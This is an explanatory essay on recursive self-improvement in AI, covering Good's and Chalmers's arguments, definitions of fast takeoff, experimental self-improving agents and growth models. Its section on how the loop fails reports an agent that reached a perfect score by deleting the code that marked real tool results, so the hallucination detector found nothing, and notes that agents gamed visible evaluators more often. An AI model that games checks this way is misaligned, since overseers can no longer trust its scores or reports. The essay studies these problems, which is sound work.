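# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what it would speed up and what it would leave fixed

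## What recursive self-improvement means and what its strongest version claims

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps build more capable AI, which then contributes more to building its own successors. People have discussed the idea since the 1960s, for most of that time as a thought experiment about machines nobody could build. It became a practical matter in the 2020s, when AI companies began using the models they sell for parts of their own research and programming. In the strongest version, the process keeps accelerating and AI far surpasses human ability within a short time. The term also covers cases where people still do most of the work, or where progress isn't speeding up at all.

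### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, gave the strongest version its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument takes only a few sentences, which come apart into these steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
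2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 4 is the most open to question, although Good used the word "unquestionably" for it. Step 3 is nearly true by definition. The philosopher David Chalmers explained why in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine that is better than people at designing machines can make one better than the best machine people can make. If people made the first machine, it can therefore make one better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

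That gives a series of ever better machines, but it leaves open how much better each one is. To get an explosion, Chalmers also needed what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument and described how it could fail. If one generation gains 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, every machine is better than its maker, but none is ever more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

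Chalmers still found the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example was Turing, whose work led to the computer, compared with an average person, whose work did not lead to anything similar. This is some evidence that a single step up in design ability can bring a large gain, but much weaker evidence that the hundredth step would bring as large a gain as the first. J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher, also saw a gap at the start of the series, because people might be able to build a mind equal to their own, and that mind might be able to do the same, without either being capable of unbounded self-improvement.

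Good's best-known line is that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity ever needs to make. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. People often omit this condition when they quote him, though Gizmodo included it.

### Seed AI and the fast takeoff

Good's machine designs other machines, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did the most to popularise the idea of recursive self-improvement, had in mind a program that works on itself. He coined the term "seed AI" for such a program. In *Re: AI*, a message to an online mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. The program uses each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can rapidly build new infrastructure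 through nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared recursive self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest gets the same sum every year, while one who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth. Human researchers improving computers resemble the first investor, since their brains stay the same. An AI that improves its own ability to make improvements resembles the second. Yudkowsky concluded that such an AI's progress should either level off quickly or "go FOOM", his term for a very rapid rise, because gradual improvement would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

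A commenter on the post called this a false dichotomy, because compound growth can have any rate. Money that compounds at 2 percent a year feeds on itself without exploding. Yudkowsky answered similar doubts by arguing that only a narrow range of growth rates matches human timescales, so a self-feeding process will probably look either stalled or explosive to people. But another commenter noted that the early stages of the loop are tied to human timescales, because human programmers and human-built factories do much of the work. The bond comparison shows why feedback matters, but the rate of growth still has to be measured.

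In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more exact meaning for "fast takeoff". He would call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. The economist Tom Cunningham (2026) quotes this definition in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of how writers since Good have used these terms. Even a slow takeoff would be startlingly fast compared with the economist Robin Hanson's 2008 estimate that the world economy doubles around every 15 years.

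### Three meanings in current use

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sorts current uses of "recursive self-improvement" into three groups. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk use it for any feedback in which AI models' abilities help improve AI models. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), use it for full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and they wrote that "we are not there yet".

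Even a single author may use "recursive self-improvement" in more than one sense. According to Cunningham's survey, Clark's newsletter in the same month distinguished a "maximalist" kind, where the AI designs its successor by itself, from a "prosaic" kind, where AI companies' productivity merely compounds.

The same fact can therefore count as recursive self-improvement for one person and not for another. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, while people still chose most of the problems. This is recursive self-improvement under the any-feedback meaning but not under the full-automation meaning. Whether it qualifies under the acceleration meaning is unclear, because a share of code is not a rate of progress. The other rows of this table are invented cases, which show that acceleration and full automation can also occur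 separately.

| Case | Any feedback | Feedback that accelerates progress | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code; people choose the problems | Yes | Cannot tell from this alone | No |
| AI tools double a laboratory's pace once, and the pace then stays level | Yes | No | No |
| People set the direction, and each model speeds up work on the next by more than the last one did | Yes | Yes | No |
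| AI builds every successor alone, but each gain is half the size of the one before | Yes | No | Yes |

Because of this confusion, METR's researchers stopped using the term for technical purposes. They ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff or computing power. The condition about inputs matters because a company that buys far more chips every year may progress faster and faster without any help from AI. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, keeps the term but uses it broadly enough to include cases where humans do almost everything and cases where the gains soon fade. This broad usage is practical for judging claims because an observer can agree that recursive self-improvement is happening and still ask how strong it is.

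### Four claims inside the strongest version

The strongest version sounds like one prediction but contains four claims:

- Full automation: AI does all the research needed to build better AI.
- Acceleration: each gain makes later gains come faster.
- Great speed: the acceleration is very large, with years of progress packed into months.
- Unlimited superiority: the resulting systems surpass humans on every task, and go on improving without end.

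None of these guarantees the next, and full automation may not even speed up progress. Cunningham's survey includes milestones from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who distinguishes "adequacy", when machines can barely keep a field going without people, from "supremacy", when removing the people would raise productivity. Between those points, a company that dismissed its researchers would still make progress, but more slowly than a rival that kept them.

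AI can also accelerate research without fully automating it. In one of three futures that Anthropic describes, people set research directions and judge results while efficiency gains compound. The acceleration could also be small. If a loop raised the pace of research by a tenth, then by a little more, and was then limited by a shortage of chips, progress would speed up for a while but little would change.

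The claim of unlimited superiority is the least closely tied to the other three. Chalmers noted that a self-improvement loop amplifies a particular capacity, such as the ability to write programs, and that other abilities improve only to the extent that they are linked to it. He thought such a link was more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raises a similar doubt about current models. Much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, so it doesn't show that they are improving at the other abilities self-improvement would need. The gains may still carry over to those abilities, but someone has to test whether they do.

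Most people who model the subject would not go as far as "without end". In some of their equations, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He thinks the equations may fit for a time, perhaps across a very large range of capability, before something makes the curve flatten. If it flattened far above human level, that would still matter enormously.

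Forecasts often combine the claims. Salvaggio quotes Patel's November 2026 prediction that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and that this would lead to AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. A reader could accept the first claim and reject the second, or doubt only the date.

### Speed constraints and ceilings

Objections to the strongest version also mix speed constraints with ceilings. A speed constraint, such as the supply of chips or the length of a training run, limits how fast progress can go. A ceiling is a level of performance on a task that no system can exceed, however it was built.

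A child learning noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) gets better by playing, so the number of games that fit into an afternoon is a speed constraint. Quicker games bring perfect play sooner. But a perfect player cannot beat another perfect player, because correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. This is a ceiling for both the child and a supercomputer, and no teacher, practice schedule or redesign of the brain would raise it.

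Yudkowsky's seed AI stops for a while at "the limits of available hardware", which is a speed constraint because someone can build more hardware. Anthropic's examples of things that intelligence cannot hurry are also speed constraints. For instance, nobody can learn what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed. Such constraints affect how fast a system improves and whether its improvement accelerates. If they hold, they delay a powerful system but don't limit how good it eventually becomes.

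Ceilings on particular tasks matter to the claim of unlimited superiority. The task space is the list of all the problems a system may face, with the best possible result on each. Self-improvement can bring a system closer to those results but doesn't change them. How much this matters depends on how close people already are to those results. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both granted that physics limits what any mind can do. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had brought humans close to the upper bound, and Yudkowsky wrote that very high limits would leave his prediction intact. They are right that a distant ceiling is no objection to an intelligence explosion. But most ten-year-olds can already reach the ceiling in noughts and crosses, and we can't tell which other tasks are like it from an argument about intelligence in general.

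Improvement can plateau without having reached a ceiling. In Chalmers's shrinking series, it levels off about 21 percent above the start because of how those machines build their successors, and a different method might go past that point. Establishing a ceiling requires showing that every possible system would stop there.

### The inputs to AI progress

Three terms help distinguish the ways developers can make AI more capable. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, the stage in which a model learns from data. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the training compute, efficiency has doubled. A scaffold is the code, tools, prompts and memory around a model that turn it into an agent, a system that can carry out long tasks by itself. A better scaffold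 can make an agent more useful without changing the model.

In the models Ord discusses, greater efficiency also increases the amount of AI labour available to the loop, which equals the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the AI running on it. Doubling efficiency on the same chips therefore doubles the workforce. Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the quantity of labour, but not yet in intelligence.

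Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If one percent more researchers brings half a percent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5, and if it stays at 0.5, doubling the staff raises discoveries by only about 41 percent. A related quantity, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate it for computing power and research labour at four leading AI companies, using data from 2014 to 2024. The two versions of its model gave conflicting results, so it remains uncertain whether a huge supply of AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips.

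### Questions for judging a claim

Someone who hears that AI has begun to improve itself, or soon will, can ask these questions in order:

1. What does the system change: its scaffold, the model, or the improver, meaning the procedure that proposes and tests the changes?
2. Do its gains make later gains come faster, or do they shrink from one round to the next?
3. How long does each round take, and how far could it shorten?
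4. If AI supplied all the thinking, which other input would hold progress back?
5. How much faster do AI companies progress because of AI, apart from what they gain by adding staff and chips?
6. Does the task in question have a mathematical ceiling, and how close do people already come to it?
7. Do the laws of physics put the goal out of reach for any system?
8. Which dangers need only speed, and so remain even if every ceiling holds?

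## Checking what a self-improving system changes

Almost every self-improving system that engineers have built runs the same loop:

1. Propose a change. A language model usually writes it.
2. Run the changed version on a set of tasks.
3. Score the results.
4. Keep the change if the score is good enough, and discard it if not.
5. Start again from whatever the loop has kept.

Suppose a programmer uses this loop to speed up a routine that sorts lists. A model suggests a new version, a test times it on a thousand lists and checks the output, and the loop keeps the new version if it is correct and faster. After fifty rounds the routine may run twice as fast, but the model is no better at writing suggestions.

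Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of the loop as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Φₖ)

Here k counts the rounds, X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback on how well X performed, and I is the improver. In the sorting example, only X changes. Recursive self-improvement requires I to change as well, and to get better at improving X.

### What the loop can rewrite

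| What changes | Example | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | A model criticises and redrafts its own translation | The model and its scaffold, so the gain ends with the task |
| The scaffold | An agent rewrites its own file-editing tool | The model inside the agent, and the benchmark that scores it |
| Training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A model trains on those of its own solutions that passed a check | The check, and usually the training method |
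| The research process | An agent designs and runs experiments | Usually the question and the standard of success |
| Chips | A program simplifies a circuit | The test that the circuit still works, and the factory |

The right-hand column nearly always includes the evaluator, the test or judge that turns a result into a score. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them improve a system against a fixed, external evaluator, while people audit the outcomes. Very few let a system rewrite its own definition of "better" without human review. Such a system would be hard to assess, because it could raise its score by changing the evaluator without getting better at the task.

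Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work. The evidence for self-improvement weakens in the same order. Redrafting answers often relies on evaluators near the bottom of this ranking. In one study that Chen and colleagues review, nine language models revised their translations of long documents, and the revisions improved fluency and style more than accuracy. Other researchers found that models with no outside feedback mostly could not correct their own reasoning, and that trying sometimes made it worse.

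Changes to a model's weights last longer than changes to its answers. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), for example, is a model that learned to build and improve machine-learning programs. Its developers prepared 5,758 tasks that a computer could run and score, then trained the model on solutions and revisions that had passed the checks. The trained model also proposes programs when the system searches for better ones, so better weights improve part of the system that does the improving. The tasks and the scoring came from outside the model.

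### The Gödel machine

The most rigorous design for a self-improving system has no benchmark at all. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with three things:

- a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be quite poor;
- a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites;
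- a set of axioms, which describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, what the designer knows about the environment, the goal, and the program's own initial code.

The goal takes the form of a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. It carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

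utility of switching now > utility of leaving the program as it is.

If the machine leaves its program as it is, the search continues, so the right-hand side of the inequality includes any better rewrite that the search would find later. Suppose a quick rewrite is worth 10 units of reward, but adopting it would rule out another, worth a net 15 units, that the search would find within the hour. Then the inequality is false for the quick rewrite, and a machine with consistent axioms cannot prove it. This reasoning leads to Schmidhuber's main theorem, that every rewrite the machine carries out is the best available, relative to its axioms, its goal and its way of searching.

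The same proof also covers changes to how the machine improves itself. A rewrite can replace the proof searcher. Because utility counts the whole future, proving that such a rewrite is useful includes proving that its effects on later rewrites are worthwhile. The machine can even change its goal, but only if the new goal is better when judged by the old one.

A Gödel machine must ignore any change that it cannot prove is an improvement. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and many proofs that do exist would take too long to find. Schmidhuber argued that this should not worry us, since people cannot do much either when no proof exists. But engineers routinely adopt unproved improvements after testing them. The Gödel machine remains a theoretical design supported by a theorem, with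 no test scores to compare with those of other systems.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, described a system that makes a change and measures what happens, instead of first proving that the change will help. They pointed out that even a simple change, such as giving a coding agent a tool for running tests, may help or confuse it, depending on the task and how developers trained the model.

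It begins with one coding agent, a scaffold around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent can run commands and edit files, though at first it can only overwrite a whole file. Each new agent then comes about as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
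4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents get a longer test.
5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

When choosing a parent, the system favours agents that score well and have few children. Each agent's weight is the product of a term that rises steeply with its score and 1/(1 + n), where n is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50 percent of tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children its weight falls to 0.1, which is still twice the weight of a childless agent that solves 20 percent.

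After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark gain is more trustworthy because picking the best of many agents on 50 tasks partly rewards luck.

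The agent learned to replace a single passage in a file, make several attempts at a problem, and have a model choose the best one, all features a human engineer would recognise. On SWE-bench, the resulting agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked, and on Polyglot it clearly beat Aider, a well-known human-built agent. It fell short of the best commercial systems of the time.

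The archive mattered a great deal. A version that always modified its latest agent reached only 23 percent on SWE-bench, because one bad change harmed every later agent. A version that always modified its best agent reached 39.7 percent. In the full run, two of the winning agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. But humans designed the archive, and the agents could not edit it, the rule for choosing parents, the benchmarks or the weights of the underlying models.

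### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve improves algorithms that people give it, some of which help to train AI. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as an evolutionary coding agent. It keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. Language models write variations on some of the better programs, an evaluator scores them, and the system uses the scores to choose which programs to vary next. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports using the system to search for mathematical constructions, says that the user typically supplies the evaluator.

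Google DeepMind (2025) announced several results from using AlphaEvolve on the company's own computing. AlphaEvolve found a better way to break up large matrix multiplications in a kernel (a small program that a chip runs over and over) used to train Google's Gemini models. This made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The DeepLearning.AI article *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* explains that the comparison was with methods experts had designed by hand. AlphaEvolve also made another widely used kernel, FlashAttention, up to 32.5 percent faster, and proposed a simpler circuit for one of Google's AI chips. According to Google Cloud, a better schedule for the company's data centres recovers an average of 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing resources.

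A kernel that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time. If that shortens the whole training run by 1 percent, the kernel took up about a twentieth of the run. Eliminating the kernel's time entirely would save only about 5 percent, so any savings beyond that have to come from other parts of the process.

Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so faster Gemini training feeds back into AlphaEvolve itself. But the feedback is weak. If each round cut training time by 1 percent, halving that time would take 69 rounds. The saving in human effort may matter more, since Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

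### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by the company Weco in which one agent rewrites another that does AI research. The system is called AIDE² because it runs one loop inside another.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measure of how well the code works. It writes and tests new versions until it has spent a fixed sum of money, then submits one. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and the grades of earlier versions, and rewrites the research agent. The outer agent was Weco's own product, which its staff had developed over two years. It used Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

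A research agent's grade is its average score on three kinds of tasks: training models, designing algorithms for hard puzzles, and building scaffolds. The scores come from data that the agent never sees while it works, so it can't optimize for that data directly. Every version has the same budget, so a higher grade can't come from a larger budget.

The main run lasted eight days without human help. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven, which raised the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

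Some of the accepted changes are easy to understand. The first research agent always worked on its best solution so far and could get stuck. The final one divides its effort among five styles of solution, and every five steps it tries a different style on the best solution. The first agent also put its whole history into each prompt, whereas the final one uses a short summary. On two benchmarks this made prompts about 50 times shorter, which leaves more money for further attempts. Other changes did nothing, such as a rule meant to guard against lucky scores, which never altered the agent's choice in any of the later tests.

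Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used in the run. The figures after ± are standard errors, and higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | First agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
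| FML-Bench (research code, percent) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent is better than the first on all four tests. Its lead over the human-built agent is convincing only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench the differences are about as large as chance would produce, and the weather result comes from three attempts at a single task. Still, eight days of automatic rewriting produced an agent that matched one that took people two years to build, although those people had to invent the general design that both agents share.

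However, the outer agent never changed during those eight days. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the outer agent edited next, but no research agent took over the editing. The run shows that the outer agent made a better research agent. A separate test is needed to find out whether that research agent would also be better at improving research agents.

### The test for a better improver

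Liu and colleagues note that a system may produce ever better agents without getting better at producing further improvements. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that the coding agents with the highest benchmark scores were not reliably the ones with the most potential for further self-improvement. Their system therefore evaluates an agent by how its descendants perform, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains.

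This finding weakens an assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that modifying an agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better must also be better at modifying itself. That inference is plausible but needs to be checked.

A direct check has four steps:

1. Take an old system and its successor, and choose a third system for both to improve.
2. Give each of them its own copy of the third system, with the same money, computing power, time and information.
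3. Score the two results on tasks that neither improver has seen.
4. Repeat the whole comparison often enough to rule out luck.

Suppose the third system starts at 40 points, and the old system and its successor each try to improve it with the same resources. If the old system raises it to 50 and the successor raises it to 55, the successor is a better improver. If both reach 50, the successor may be better at other work, but it is no better at improving this system. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, uses the term "recursive gain" for passing a test of this kind. A successor can also pass by making a comparable improvement with less work. Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a series of successors, a stricter usage than Ord's.

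According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), Duan and colleagues distinguish between "structural" and "effective" recursion. Recursion is structural when a change made in one round helps to control a later round. It is effective when the change also leads to better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment. Structural recursion can be established by reading the code, but establishing effective recursion requires an experiment.

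Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent made every change, so the improver never improved. It reached 39 percent on SWE-bench, against 50 percent for the full system, and 28 percent on Polyglot, against 38 percent. Its gains came early and then tapered off. Only 32.5 percent of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3 percent in the full system. These figures are encouraging, but the two versions had unequal resources. Although they ran for the same number of rounds, the full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and the comparison run about $10,000. They also built up different archives, so after the first rounds they were no longer improving the same agents.

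STOP, a 2024 system, applies a program that improves other programs to its own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round when GPT-4 wrote the code, but fell with weaker models.

**AIDE².** The "ignition test" by Srikanth and colleagues is the closest match to the four steps. They gave the outer agent's job to the best research agent from the first half of the main run. This new agent and the human-built outer agent each made three runs of 50 steps, all starting from the same code. The average final grade was 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The new agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, which could be a sign of recursive gain. Because each agent had only three runs, Srikanth and colleagues judged the result inconclusive and claimed only that the new agent was not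 obviously worse at the job.

Checking whether an improver has improved can cost far more than producing it did. The researchers needed more runs to draw stronger conclusions, but these were too expensive because every step of the outer loop requires a research agent to work through the entire set of tasks several times. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. Here that would mean 12 runs for each agent and 1,200 steps in all, not counting any testing on new benchmarks.

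Changes to weights make the test harder still. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots and other machines that act in the world, proposes a control to test whether an improver has learned from its earlier repairs. Researchers give it new failures to repair, once with the knowledge it has gained and once without. If that knowledge is in a memory file, a prompt or code, they can simply remove it. If training has spread it through the model's weights, they can't remove it this way and need to design the control differently.

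A fair test must also include the original agent as a baseline. An agent that has spent thousands of dollars rewriting itself should do better than the original agent does when it spends the same amount on extra attempts. *Dalek* cites a 2026 comparison with matched budgets in which automatically rewriting scaffolds did not consistently beat that baseline.

Surveys of the wider field reach similar conclusions. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but they find no proof yet of self-improvement that reliably accelerates. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reviews work on agents that act in physical or simulated worlds. Most of that work achieves self-improvement, but few systems change their own improver.

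### How the loop fails

A self-improvement loop selects changes by their score, which can rise without progress toward the real goal. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With very long inputs, the model sometimes made up a tool result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold put special markers around real tool results, and counted a fault whenever the model wrote those markers itself. One agent legitimately reduced the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 by deleting the code that added the markers, so the detector found no faults, even though the agent had been instructed to leave the markers alone. Selecting by score alone would have favored the second agent.

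Hiding the evaluator reduces gaming but doesn't prevent it. The detector's code was already hidden in that experiment, and Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the evaluator. The results from AIDE² are more hopeful. Srikanth and colleagues asked its research agents to speed up kernels, then checked whether the faster kernels still helped in real training runs. The first agent's kernels failed this check in 55 percent of 38 cases and the final agent's in 32 percent, although nothing in the loop had rewarded genuine gains. The human-built agent failed in 39 percent, so the final agent beat it by only about three cases.

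A rewrite can also get a high grade by chance. All later rewrites then build on it, and the loop may reject better candidates because their grades are lower.

Chen and colleagues found that training a model on its own output works where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics, and degrades where it can't. One reason is that a model judging its own work tends to approve its own mistakes, which training then reinforces. Another is model collapse, in which a model loses the rarer information it had learned. Suppose one in every 1,000 texts a model writes mentions a certain disease, and its successor is trained only on a random sample of 1,000 texts from that model. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case neither the successor nor the models trained after it can learn about it. Real training sets are much larger, but they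 also contain much rarer things. Rejecting wrong answers does not solve this problem, because a checker can't restore right answers that the model no longer produces.

Finally, gains may not carry over to other tasks or models. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run worked well with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5 percent of tasks with the new scaffold and 19 percent with the original. But the scaffold from the Polyglot run, which used a different model for the tests, raised the same Claude model's Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The SWE-bench agent doubled the starting score on Polyglot, to 28.9 percent, while the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 percent. A scaffold that suits one model may therefore improve the next one only slightly, and a loop that improves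 only the scaffold would have to make some of its gains again whenever a new model arrives.

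## Calculating whether gains speed up later gains

Progress can slow down even when each AI system is better at improving AI than the system that built it, because the remaining improvements may be harder to find. Economists use a standard model to weigh a growing research workforce against increasingly difficult problems. The model fits AI once AI systems replace the researchers.

### The growth equation

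Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, starting at 1. In the simplest version of the model,

growth of A per month = c × A^r

where c sets the initial pace and r is the growth exponent. At r = 0, A rises by the same amount every month, however large it already is. At r = 1, it rises by the same percentage every month, like money in a savings account. If r is above 1, the percentage itself goes up as A goes up, so progress accelerates.

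The time each doubling takes follows from this. Going from 2 to 4 covers twice the distance of going from 1 to 2, but A grows 2^r times as fast along the way. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r times as long as the one before. If the first takes 6 months, the totals in months are:

| Doublings completed | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 12 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
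| 10 | 121 | 60 | 35 |

Ten doublings make A about a thousand times larger. The tenth takes 21 months at r = 0.8 and less than 2 months at r = 1.2. At r = 1.2 the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 46 months, so A reaches infinity in the equation after that time.

An exponent below 1 still allows a lot of progress. At r = 0.8, efficiency rises a thousandfold in ten years. The three cases are hard to tell apart early on, since after two doublings they differ by less than two months. Someone with a year of data would need very precise measurements to tell which case applies.

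### Deriving r from a model of research

The economist Charles Jones published the underlying model in 1995 to explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady while the number of researchers kept rising. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. With constant exponents, it reads

growth of A = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more of them work at once. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. λ is usually below 1 because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas get to find as A grows. If β = 0, a fixed staff can keep A growing by the same percentage forever. If β = 1, the same staff adds a fixed amount to A each month, so percentage growth halves every time A doubles.

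As long as the researchers are human, L doesn't depend on A. The exponent on A is then 1 − β, and any increase in difficulty keeps it below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that it has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which is why those industries needed more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, K. The workforce then grows in step with efficiency, so L = K × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

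growth of A = c × K^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

and therefore r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that the growth of the workforce outpaces the growth in difficulty. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2. Swap the two numbers and it is 0.8.

The derivation assumes that improvements in training efficiency also make models cheaper to run. That is often true, but a new training method can produce a better model that costs just as much to run. The benefit then has to come from better researchers instead of more of them.

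Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the balance between workforce and difficulty in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same hardware runs two researchers. Suppose each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, such as 2, then 6, then 18. The doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers required more than doubles each time.

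Eth and Davidson also use the letter r, but for a different quantity, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's model this equals λ/β. It has the same threshold of 1, because λ/β is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, but the two measures differ everywhere else. To avoid confusion, the rest of this section calls λ/β the research return and keeps r for the growth exponent. The conversion is

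r = 1 + λ × (1 − 1/research return)

In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the research return is 3 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With λ = 1, as in their calculation, the growth exponent is 1.67. In another example, the research return is 0.7, which makes the exponent 0.57, and the next four doublings lengthen to 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even with this slowdown, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

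A smaller λ brings the growth exponent closer to 1 but never past it. If the research return is 3 but λ is only 0.3, the growth exponent is 1.2 instead of 1.67, so progress still accelerates, but far less sharply. An estimate of the research return can therefore show whether progress would accelerate, but not how sharply.

### Estimates from past research

The research return, λ/β, is easier to measure than λ or β separately. In Jones's model, efficiency can grow at a steady percentage rate only if research input grows fast enough to cancel out the rising difficulty. The research return is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency doubles twice while input doubles once, the research return is 2.

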